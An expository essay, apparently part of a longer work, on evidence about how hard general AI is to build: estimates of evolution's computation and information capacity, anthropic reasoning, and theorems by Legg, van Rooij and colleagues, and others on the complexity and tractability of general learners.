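In *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), the computer scientist Chris Watkins imagines a geneticist, Alice, who can send messages from her prison cell only by breeding fruit flies. She catches wild flies, chooses which breed in each generation, and releases the last generation. Her colleague Bob catches one fly outside, reads its genome and decodes the message. Bob may catch only one because Watkins wants to measure the information that each member of a species carries. If Alice can reliably produce M distinguishable varieties of fly, she can send log₂ M bits. The capacity of this channel is an upper limit on the information that selection, artificial or natural, can put into a genome.

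In Watkins's model, a genome is a string of L binary digits, and Alice's message is an ideal genome of the same length. In each generation, she breeds from the half of the flies whose genomes match the ideal at the most positions. Mutation then corrupts the message by flipping each digit in the offspring's genomes with probability u.

Alice could try to keep all her breeding flies identical to the ideal. This works only while more than half of the offspring have no mutations, which requires e^(−uL) > ½, or L < ln 2 / u. With u = 0.001, the limit is 693 bits. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster had already derived this limit for the earliest replicating molecules. In a longer sequence, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

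Sexual reproduction allows a much longer message if Alice gives up on accuracy. She can use a genome so long that each digit is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and spread the message over all of them, as an error-correcting code does on a noisy telephone line. If a fraction p of the digits are right, each digit carries 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The fraction settles where selection adds as many correct digits as mutation removes:

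2u(p − ½) = α√v.

Here v is the variance between flies in their fraction of correct digits, and α is about 0.8 when the better half breeds. If each offspring draws every digit from a randomly chosen parent, v is about p(1 − p)/L. For very long genomes the capacity then approaches

α² / (8 ln 2 · u²) ≈ 0.115 / u² bits.

With u = 0.001 again and a genome of 10 million digits, the equation gives p ≈ 0.563. In each generation, mutation spoils about 1,250 more digits than it corrects, and selection makes up the loss. Each digit carries only about 0.011 bits, but the whole genome carries about 113,000 bits, more than 160 times the limit for exact copies.

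Sex helps because it gives selection more variation to work on. Clones of one parent differ only in their new mutations, so v is about u/L, or 0.001/L in the example, compared with nearly 0.25/L under free mixing. Watkins finds that the capacity without sex grows only as log N / u, where N is the population size. With the usual approximation for the best of N random draws, the limit is about log₂ N / u. A population of 250 clones could hold at most about 8,000 bits, even if Alice always bred from the single best fly. By Watkins's formula for small populations, 250 sexual flies could hold about 57,000 bits, which would take more than 10¹⁷ clones to match.

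This result weakens one reason for treating most human DNA as filler. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that selection can protect at most 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA against mutation. But a simulation of a sexual population did not match his limit. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of DNA selection could protect rose as the inverse square of the mutation rate, as in Watkins's formula. If that holds generally, the entire genome could be meaningful. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* rightly cautions that a failed proof of the 25-megabyte limit doesn't show that the genome contains more. None of this affects the limit of 6 billion bits for the whole genome.

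Watkins acknowledges the model's limits. Real offspring have two parents rather than a whole population of them, and some stretches of DNA must be accurate for a cell to work at all. He also doesn't know whether such diffuse codes arise in nature. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) instead measures how far selection moves a population from the state that chance alone would produce, and shows that this distance also limits how precisely selection can specify an organism's traits.

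Alice has a great advantage over anyone searching for a design for intelligence. She knows the ideal genome, and every correct digit improves a fly's score, so her search always has a small next step available. We can't determine from channel capacity whether the route to intelligence also had such steps.

### If blind evolution managed it

The roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher David Chalmers and others have argued that engineers can probably build human-level AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success is evidence that workable designs are not too hard to find by any method. In the second, engineers would rerun evolution on computers, so the argument requires an estimate of how much computation that would take.

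Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The more general version also assumes that engineers can find whatever evolution found without extreme difficulty. This second assumption needs support from outside biology, and someone already confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

The assumption about evolution is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can observe only what is compatible with their own existence. Carter (1983) pointed out that scientists who allow for the limits of their instruments should also allow for their own limits as living organisms. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. We therefore seem unable to tell from our own existence which case is true.

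Whether it does depends on the unsettled question of how people should reason about which observer they are, known as self-locating belief. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone discovers that she is in one of rooms 1 to 10 and has to judge which way the coin fell.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were a random member of a reference class, which here is all the people created. Everybody has a low room number if the coin fell heads, but only 1 per cent do if it fell tails, so she gives heads a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that her existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before she sees her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by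 the same factor, so she gives heads a probability of 1/2.

Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence for either easy or hard evolution. But under SIA, someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely must conclude that easy evolution is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, it would make no practical difference to that conclusion.

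SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence usually arose early, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if it were common, we might expect to see signs of it in the sky. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare. They also report that many people distrust SIA because it requires anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. A principle that settles cosmological questions without observations is a weak basis for an engineering estimate, so the evidence that counts under SSA deserves more attention.

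### What octopuses and crows add

Under SSA, we can still learn from traits that were not necessary for humans to exist. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it occurs either on 1 per cent of the planets with observers like us or on all of them. Its presence on Earth then favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside the human line of descent.

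Similar abilities have evolved independently in distantly related animals. This convergent evolution makes it unlikely that evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was extraordinarily hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, but octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

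Shulman's slides list three explanations that remain open. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve from that worm-like common ancestor. The last stretch, from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence, may be hard. Or the ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend.

The absence of another species at the human level is only weak evidence that the last stretch is hard, because humans have occupied the niche of the dominant tool-user and driven competitors extinct. Clever animals may also resemble chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that don't extend to other tasks. Eyes show that a trait that evolves repeatedly may still depend on luck in the common ancestor. They developed in many lineages with very different anatomies, but they all use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already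 had.

Carter noted that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is of the same order as how long the planet can support life. He put that period at about 10 billion years, while Shulman and Bostrom use a newer estimate of 5.5 billion. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve would match the lifetime of a star. If the typical time were much shorter, we would probably have appeared sooner. Carter therefore thought it more likely that it is far longer, and that intelligence on Earth was a rare early success.

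The economist Robin Hanson compared this situation to picking locks. Suppose that five locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open by trial and error, and that we hear only from people who opened all five within one hour. In those successful runs, the three hardest locks take about the same amount of time. Replacing the hardest with one that takes a million years on average would hardly change these times. We therefore can't tell from successful runs how hard each step was, but we can learn something about how many hard steps there were.

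If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within 5.5 billion years, the fraction that succeed with at least 1.1 billion years to spare is

(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

This probability is 21 per cent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. Earth's history is therefore strong evidence against a hundred hard steps but not against seven, any of which could be almost impossibly hard. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may not be so improbable.

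For engineers, where the hard steps occurred in evolution matters more than how many there were. If the origin of life was nearly impossible, that doesn't make AI harder to build, because engineers don't need to reinvent the cell. A nearly impossible step in the evolution of nerve cells or brains would be a much greater obstacle. Convergent evolution is evidence against such a step after the first nervous systems appeared, but it cannot rule one out in the evolution of those first nervous systems, because all intelligent animals inherited them.

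### Adding up evolution's computation

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve in this sense, the search could have been enormous. Shulman and Bostrom estimate its size as the computation needed to simulate all the nervous systems that existed over a billion years of evolution. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include other animals. That makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per second, depending on how much detail matters. To finish in one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than evolution did. They put the required speed at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their inputs give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

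These are speeds, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the inputs imply a total of roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a similar total with fewer steps, as one input to a forecast of AI development. She took the average ancestor to be about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and multiplied three rough numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second per animal = 10⁴¹ operations.

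The estimate covers the time from the first neurons to the present. Cotra counts the nervous systems of all these small animals, although only a few were ancestors of humans, because the others were part of the search too. She acknowledges that the estimate leaves out everything before neurons, and that for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nerves.

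Other estimates start from energy or chemistry, and Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews several of them. Ege Erdil began with the energy the Earth receives and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that played no part in evolution, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰. The blogger Meandering Moose argued that only a molecular simulation of organisms and their surroundings gives a true upper bound, and put it at 10⁶⁰ operations. That figure assumes one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too low.

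Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count every biologically useful molecular change, such as the making or breaking of a chemical bond. They divide the energy that life captures from sunlight by the energy of a bond and find 10³³ to 10³⁵ changes per second, or 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over the history of life. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) counts only operations on DNA and related molecules. Its first estimate would have required about a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs, so the paper lowers it to fit the available energy. The result is less than 10³⁰ to 10³² operations per second, or at most 10⁴⁷ to 10⁴⁹ over 4 billion years.

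| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Solar energy, converted at the human body's rate | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Activity of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, from their inputs | Simulated neurons, at various levels of detail | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Solar energy, after deductions from the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone* | Operations on DNA and related molecules | below 10⁴⁷ to 10⁴⁹ |
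| Lloyd and Reilly | Useful molecular changes | 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² |
| Meandering Moose | Atoms in organisms and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

The totals differ by twenty orders of magnitude mainly because an "operation" means something different in each row. Breaking a chemical bond is not equivalent to a multiplication on a computer, and most of the bonds that Lloyd and Reilly count served to keep cells alive. Lloyd and Reilly contrast their 10⁵⁰ with the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits of text used to train language models, and conclude that it may be too soon to expect AI to match nature's sophistication. But the first figure is the number of operations in a search, and the second is an amount of information learned from data. The human genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits from evolution's search, far less than the text.

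### How loose the upper bound is

If engineers can search at least as efficiently as evolution did, evolution's total is an upper bound on what their search should need. There are good reasons to think they can do much better. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defences against parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could also use a graded series of intelligence tests, which evolution can't. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such inefficiencies could reduce the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no basis for choosing between these numbers. Cotra adds that the size of animal populations depends on what their habitat can support, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

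Cotra also offered some evidence from AI itself. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations to train. By her count, evolution performed more than that every second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She put the chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than her evolutionary estimate at about 10 per cent, and thought 25 per cent was also defensible.

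The bound could be too low if engineers had to simulate the environment as well as the brains. Natural evolution took place in an existing world, but a simulation would have to compute one. Nuño Sempere suggested two modest substitutes, the video game Minecraft and a model of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware used for either one for a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ operations, a negligible addition to 10⁴¹. Simulating the environment atom by atom would take more computation than anyone could conceivably supply. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would be necessary, since an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

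Luck is a more serious problem for the bound. If intelligence evolves on only one in K planets with life, an engineer who reruns evolution should expect to need about K runs, so Earth's total understates the computation needed by that factor. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises this objection to Cotra's figure. Erdil estimated that the correction would raise the figure by at most six orders of magnitude, from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. He also argued that no correction is necessary if all the relevant abilities developed in the last 10 million years, because hard evolutionary steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Both results depend on Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise, and the bound would be useless if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets.

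A commenter on the same post rejected the whole approach, arguing that evolution's total "completely fails to postdict the success of deep learning". This is a good objection to using 10⁴¹ as a best guess, because neural networks learned to recognise objects with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used to develop animal vision. Such successes are compatible with 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, but they are a reason to expect that the computation actually needed is well below it.

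## What mathematics proves about the length of a general learning program

Biological evidence gives only upper bounds on the program's length, since a program much shorter than the brain's design might do the same job. A lower bound has to come from mathematics. It seems that any such bound must be small, because several completely general learning methods take only a few lines to write down.

### General methods in a few lines

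Ray Solomonoff, one of the three inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, wanted a way to predict the next symbol of any sequence. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with every program for a universal computer and discards those whose output contradicts the symbols so far. The remaining programs vote on the next symbol. A program p has a vote of 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit of length halves its influence. For a string x, the total vote is

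M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Suppose that only three programs remain, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. If the shortest predicts 0 and the other two predict 1, the votes are 4/32 against 2/32, and 0 has a probability of two thirds.

Solomonoff induction learns quickly. If the shortest program for a sequence has K bits, the total vote never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, because that program never drops out. The total vote starts at no more than 1 and at least halves each time the method gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K times. On a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, the method makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

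But no computer can carry it out exactly. To work out the votes, one must know which programs will eventually print x, and some programs run forever without printing another symbol. No general procedure can identify these, as in the busy beaver game. As a computer runs more programs for longer, the votes it has counted rise towards their true values, but it cannot determine how close they are.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, found the same trade-off without using probabilities. Their prediction systems are lists of laws, each of which prohibits certain continuations of the data, and a user who will tolerate N mistakes relies on the first N laws. They built a universal system that is at least as precise as any other if the user tolerates cN mistakes instead of N. It interleaves all the systems, with the laws of the kth system in every 2ᵏth place, so the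 constant c roughly doubles from one system to the next. The construction works because a program can take any finite time to detect a broken law. They note that universal systems are generally impossible if the laws must be fully computable.

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, treats every program q as a possible environment and chooses the policy π that maximises

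Σ 2^(−|q|) R(π, q),

where the sum covers the environments consistent with the agent's experience, and R(π, q) is the total reward that π would collect in q up to some horizon. AIXI is as incomputable as the votes it uses.

Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. It admits a program only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set length, that the program never overestimates its future reward. At every turn, it runs all admitted programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl does at least as well as any program it admits, but each action takes about 2ˡ × t steps. Even if l were 48,000 bits, Smith's smallest figure for what human intelligence adds to an animal's, 2ˡ would be about 10¹⁴⁴⁴⁹, compared with 10⁶⁰ for the highest estimate of evolution's entire computation.

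Leonid Levin's search method of 1973 applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check. It proceeds in rounds, and in round i it runs each program p for 2^(i−|p|) steps. If no program is the beginning of another, a round takes at most 2ⁱ steps in total. A program that finds and checks a solution in t steps therefore succeeds after at most about

4 × 2^|p| × t

steps of the whole search. A 20-bit program that needs one second would take up to seven weeks to succeed in this way, and a 44-bit program up to about 2.2 million years. The factor 2^|p| stays the same as the problem gets larger, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a constant. In a search for AGI, t would also have to include the education of each candidate.

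### Legg's theorem

These methods either cannot run at all or take far too long. Computable predictors such as the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm learn some complex sequences but not others. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2018, first appeared in 2006), Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be both short and very general.

He set the conditions generously. A predictor is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always answers with a guess at the next symbol. It has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes, and the sequences themselves must be computable. Legg proved that a predictor p able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must satisfy

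K(p) > n − c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Run p on the empty string and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on the symbols written so far, write down the opposite of its new guess, and repeat this step forever.
3. The result is a computable sequence, because p always answers, and p guesses every symbol of it wrongly.
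4. The program that writes this sequence consists of p and a fixed set of instructions for running p and reversing its guesses. If these instructions take c bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.
5. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. Therefore K(p) + c > n.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The procedure writes the opposite of each guess, producing 101010..., an extremely simple sequence that this predictor gets wrong at every symbol. An improved predictor might guess 0 twice and then guess whatever symbol appeared two places back. It gets only the first symbol of 101010... wrong, but the same procedure now produces 11001100..., which it gets wrong at every symbol. Any further improvement has its own counterexample, which is never much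 more complex than the predictor.

Random guessing doesn't help. If p gives probabilities instead of definite guesses, the procedure can estimate them and always write the symbol to which p assigns the lower probability, so p does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, because a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor stores the number h of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols, then predicts the next symbol of one whose output matches the data. Once k is large enough, only the h programs with infinite output can print that many symbols. Since h is finite, the data eventually rule out all the wrong ones. For n = 10,000, it takes about 10,028 bits to write h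 down.

Nearly all of this predictor's length comes from h, which nobody can calculate in general. If a short program could compute h from n, the predictor would need only that program and n, making it far shorter than the theorem allows. Its 10,028 bits therefore record only how many programs go on printing forever, not facts about any world it might predict.

### Which sequences make a predictor long

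The theorem allows a learner to be simpler than what it learns. Legg's example is a predictor that always guesses 0. On a million random bits followed by endless zeros, it makes about half a million errors and then no more. A slightly longer predictor that looks for repetition can learn any endlessly repeated string, however complex. Turing also wanted his child machine to be simpler than what it would learn.

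A predictor has to be long only for sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg describes a single predictor, of fixed length, that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It goes through the programs in a fixed order and takes its next prediction from the first one whose output agrees with the data. As n grows, the right program gets enough time, and every wrong program ahead of it eventually contradicts the data or runs too slowly. The same argument works if the limit is 2 to the power 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ.

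This covers every sequence that anyone could compute in practice. A single short program could predict all of them if running time didn't matter. But to guess the 101st symbol, Legg's predictor must run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. The total is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, more than the highest estimate for the whole of evolution.

The lower bound applies again when predictors must also be fast. Reversing a guess takes almost no computation, so the program that defeats a fast predictor takes little longer per symbol than the predictor does. Legg points out that the theorem therefore has an analogue for any complexity measure that includes time or memory. The theorem also extends to agents that act for reward, because they must predict which actions will earn it.

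Even so, the theorem sets no lower limit on the length of an AGI, because nobody requires an AGI to learn every sequence of a given complexity. People can't do that either. If a computable process produces a person's guesses, Legg's procedure can turn that process into a sequence that the person would always get wrong. A system can match people across the broad range of intellectual tasks and still fail on such sequences.

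### What no proof can establish

For every n, some programs can learn to predict all sequences of complexity up to n. Legg's last theorem shows that for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number m such that, when n is above m, the system cannot prove that any particular program is one of them.

The argument resembles Bédard's proof that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that for every n there were a proof that some particular predictor learns everything up to complexity n. A short search program could then list all possible proofs until it found one of these, and print the predictor. Apart from n itself, the search program has a fixed length, so its total length grows only with log n. But such a predictor needs about n bits, so for large n no program that short can print one. Chaitin had already used this kind of reasoning to show that a formal system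 cannot prove a string's complexity beyond some limit. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes Chaitin's result in a list of theorems relevant to AI. Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

Legg concludes that beyond some point, work on very general prediction algorithms must become mainly experimental. That is reasonable for predictors meant to learn everything up to a given complexity, but proofs about more limited abilities are still possible. Legg proves that his fixed predictor learns every sequence within the time limit, which already includes every sequence anyone could compute in practice.

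### The Ingenia theorem

Legg's result is about arbitrary sequences, but another theorem supposedly concerns human-level AI directly. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of the problem's size. They named the theorem after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions.

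Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, of at most K bits, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of appropriate ones in situation s, the requirement is

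Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here n is the number of bits that describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If a situation takes 100 bits to describe and one of two possible behaviours is appropriate, a margin of 1/n² means choosing the appropriate one 50.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

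The proof is a reduction, showing that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast method. The problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, is to decide from random samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, whether some efficient program of at most k bits gives every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

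If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps a moderate number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

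The result is correct with high probability, so a fast learning method would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that no such method exists, that claims of AGI's inevitability are false, and that any AI built in the near future is a "decoy" that only looks human-like. They add that dividing cognition into parts would not help, because a tractable way to learn and reassemble the parts would be a tractable way to learn the whole.

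### What the proof leaves out

The flaw is in the first step of the reduction, where arbitrary labels replace human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the symbol D means the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method learns every function of this kind, which Guerzhoy notes was already well known.

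He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" would leave every step of the proof unchanged, so it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. A similar substitution would imply that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

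Guerzhoy compares this to assuming that a particular case of logical satisfiability (SAT) is hard because the general problem is NP-hard. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. A simple method solves it quickly when every condition involves only two variables, so one has to examine a particular case to show that it is hard.

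Van Rooij and colleagues argued that Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than any real engineer's, so its difficulty is a lower bound on theirs. Perfect data and a low standard do make her task easier. But her method must also work for every distribution, which no real engineer's method has to do, and nobody has shown that the easier conditions outweigh this requirement.

Guerzhoy writes that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that a fast program can sample the distribution, because this condition excludes some impossible cases. He replies that the condition still allows distributions in which the supposed human behaviour is ungrammatical nonsense, or the output of a cryptographic function designed to resist prediction.

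One possible repair is to point out that people can follow instructions. Someone with pen and paper can compute a cryptographic function, so human behaviour might contain unlearnable parts after all. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. If the data included their written working, a machine could learn from the steps, and without it the problem might become artificial. For example, an engineer wouldn't need to predict a message that someone had encrypted with a secret key. People couldn't learn to do that from examples either, so a machine that fails at it may still match them.

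The low standard in the theorem also weakens this repair. Ingenia's program only has to beat chance over all situations together, so it can guess on the cryptographic ones and make up the difference elsewhere. In conversation, a random string of letters is almost never an appropriate reply, so a language model that answered one question in a hundred sensibly would easily beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this standard and make errors in exponentially many situations. The theorem concerns how the resources needed for learning grow with n, so a test at one value of n can't refute it, but their description doesn't fit how these systems perform in the situations people usually encounter.

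None of this proves that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy says he has not proved it. A proof that it is easy or hard would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learning method suit some patterns better than others. For example, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole picture, suit photographs well. A method with suitable biases for human behaviour may or may not exist.

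Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an objection to the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP). Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. He argues that if producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP is more reasonable than believing in such an event.

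This argument infers too much about a single case from growth rates. Even if the number of operations required grows exponentially, it may still be feasible at one particular size, and evolution had at least 10⁴⁰ operations available by the estimates in the previous section. The observation selection effect discussed there also applies, although Guerzhoy mentions it and does not consider it a satisfactory answer.

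### The worst case and the actual world

Legg's theorem and the Ingenia theorem both describe the worst case. Legg constructs a sequence to defeat the predictor, and van Rooij and colleagues require success on every distribution. Considering the average case doesn't help if the average includes every logically possible problem. There are eight possible sequences of three bits, and any rule that predicts the third bit from the first two is right for exactly four of them, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or break. David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorems generalise this. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them, all methods of induction perform equally well when every problem is equally likely.

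Real-world problems are far from equally likely. Objects keep their shapes, nearby points in a picture tend to have similar colours, and people mostly speak in sentences. A learner that assumes such regularities does better on the problems it meets, though worse on others that it never meets. How long a general learning program must be therefore depends on how many of these assumptions it needs from the start, which the two theorems don't establish.

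In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) proposed that the number is large. He hypothesized, without proof, that an agent can learn a set of goals efficiently only if it starts with pieces of information specific to those goals, and that larger sets of goals need longer starting programs. Legg's theorem doesn't establish how much an efficient learner needs, because it requires only that a predictor succeed eventually.

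Raj also estimated how much work it would take evolution to find such a starting program. If the program has C bits and each improvement requires getting R bits right at once, the work grows with 2ᴿ × C² / R. Raj took C as 400 million bits, from estimates of the useful part of the genome, and allowed 25 years to test a finished agent. With a billion agents tested at a time, evolution would take about 170 million years if R = 30 and about 130 billion years if R = 40. The length of the program affects the result much less than the size of the steps, which no one has measured. Because Raj took C from the genome, his figure is not independent evidence of how long the starting program must be.

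### Difficulty relative to a learner

In 2019 François Chollet proposed a definition that counts what a learner already has. He starts with the generalization difficulty of a task, which depends on the training that comes before the test:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

H stands for Kolmogorov complexity. Sol is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training material. The numerator is the amount of information one must add to TrainSol to get Sol. GD is 0 if the training solution already passes the test and 1 if it is no help.

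Two further quantities describe the learner. Its priors, P, are the share of Sol's information that it has before training:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | learner at the start)] / H(Sol).

Its experience, E, adds up the relevant information that each step of training offers and the learner does not yet have, again divided by H(Sol). Chollet's measure of intelligence is based on the ratio

GD / (P + E),

which he weights by the level of skill and the value of the task, and averages over courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks. A learner scores well if it handles unfamiliar tests after starting with little and seeing little.

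Suppose Sol takes 1,000 bits and 300 of them are missing from the training solution, so GD is 0.3. If the training supplies exactly the other 700 bits, the learner must have already had the missing 300, so P is also 0.3. A learner that absorbs everything the first time has E = 0.7 and a ratio of 0.3. Another learner with the same priors forgets much of what it sees and needs the information repeated, which raises E to 2.7. Its ratio is 0.1, although both learners end up with the same skill.

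Unlike Legg's theorem, this definition does not require success on every simple sequence. The tasks can be limited to those that people face, and built-in knowledge about the world counts explicitly as P. But the choice of reference language still affects the result. Suppose a machine trains on sums of one-digit numbers and is tested on sums of long numbers. If the reference language has a built-in command for addition, the shortest training solution is probably that command, and the task has no generalization difficulty. In a language without the command, a table of the hundred one-digit sums might be shorter than a general procedure, which would make the same task difficult.

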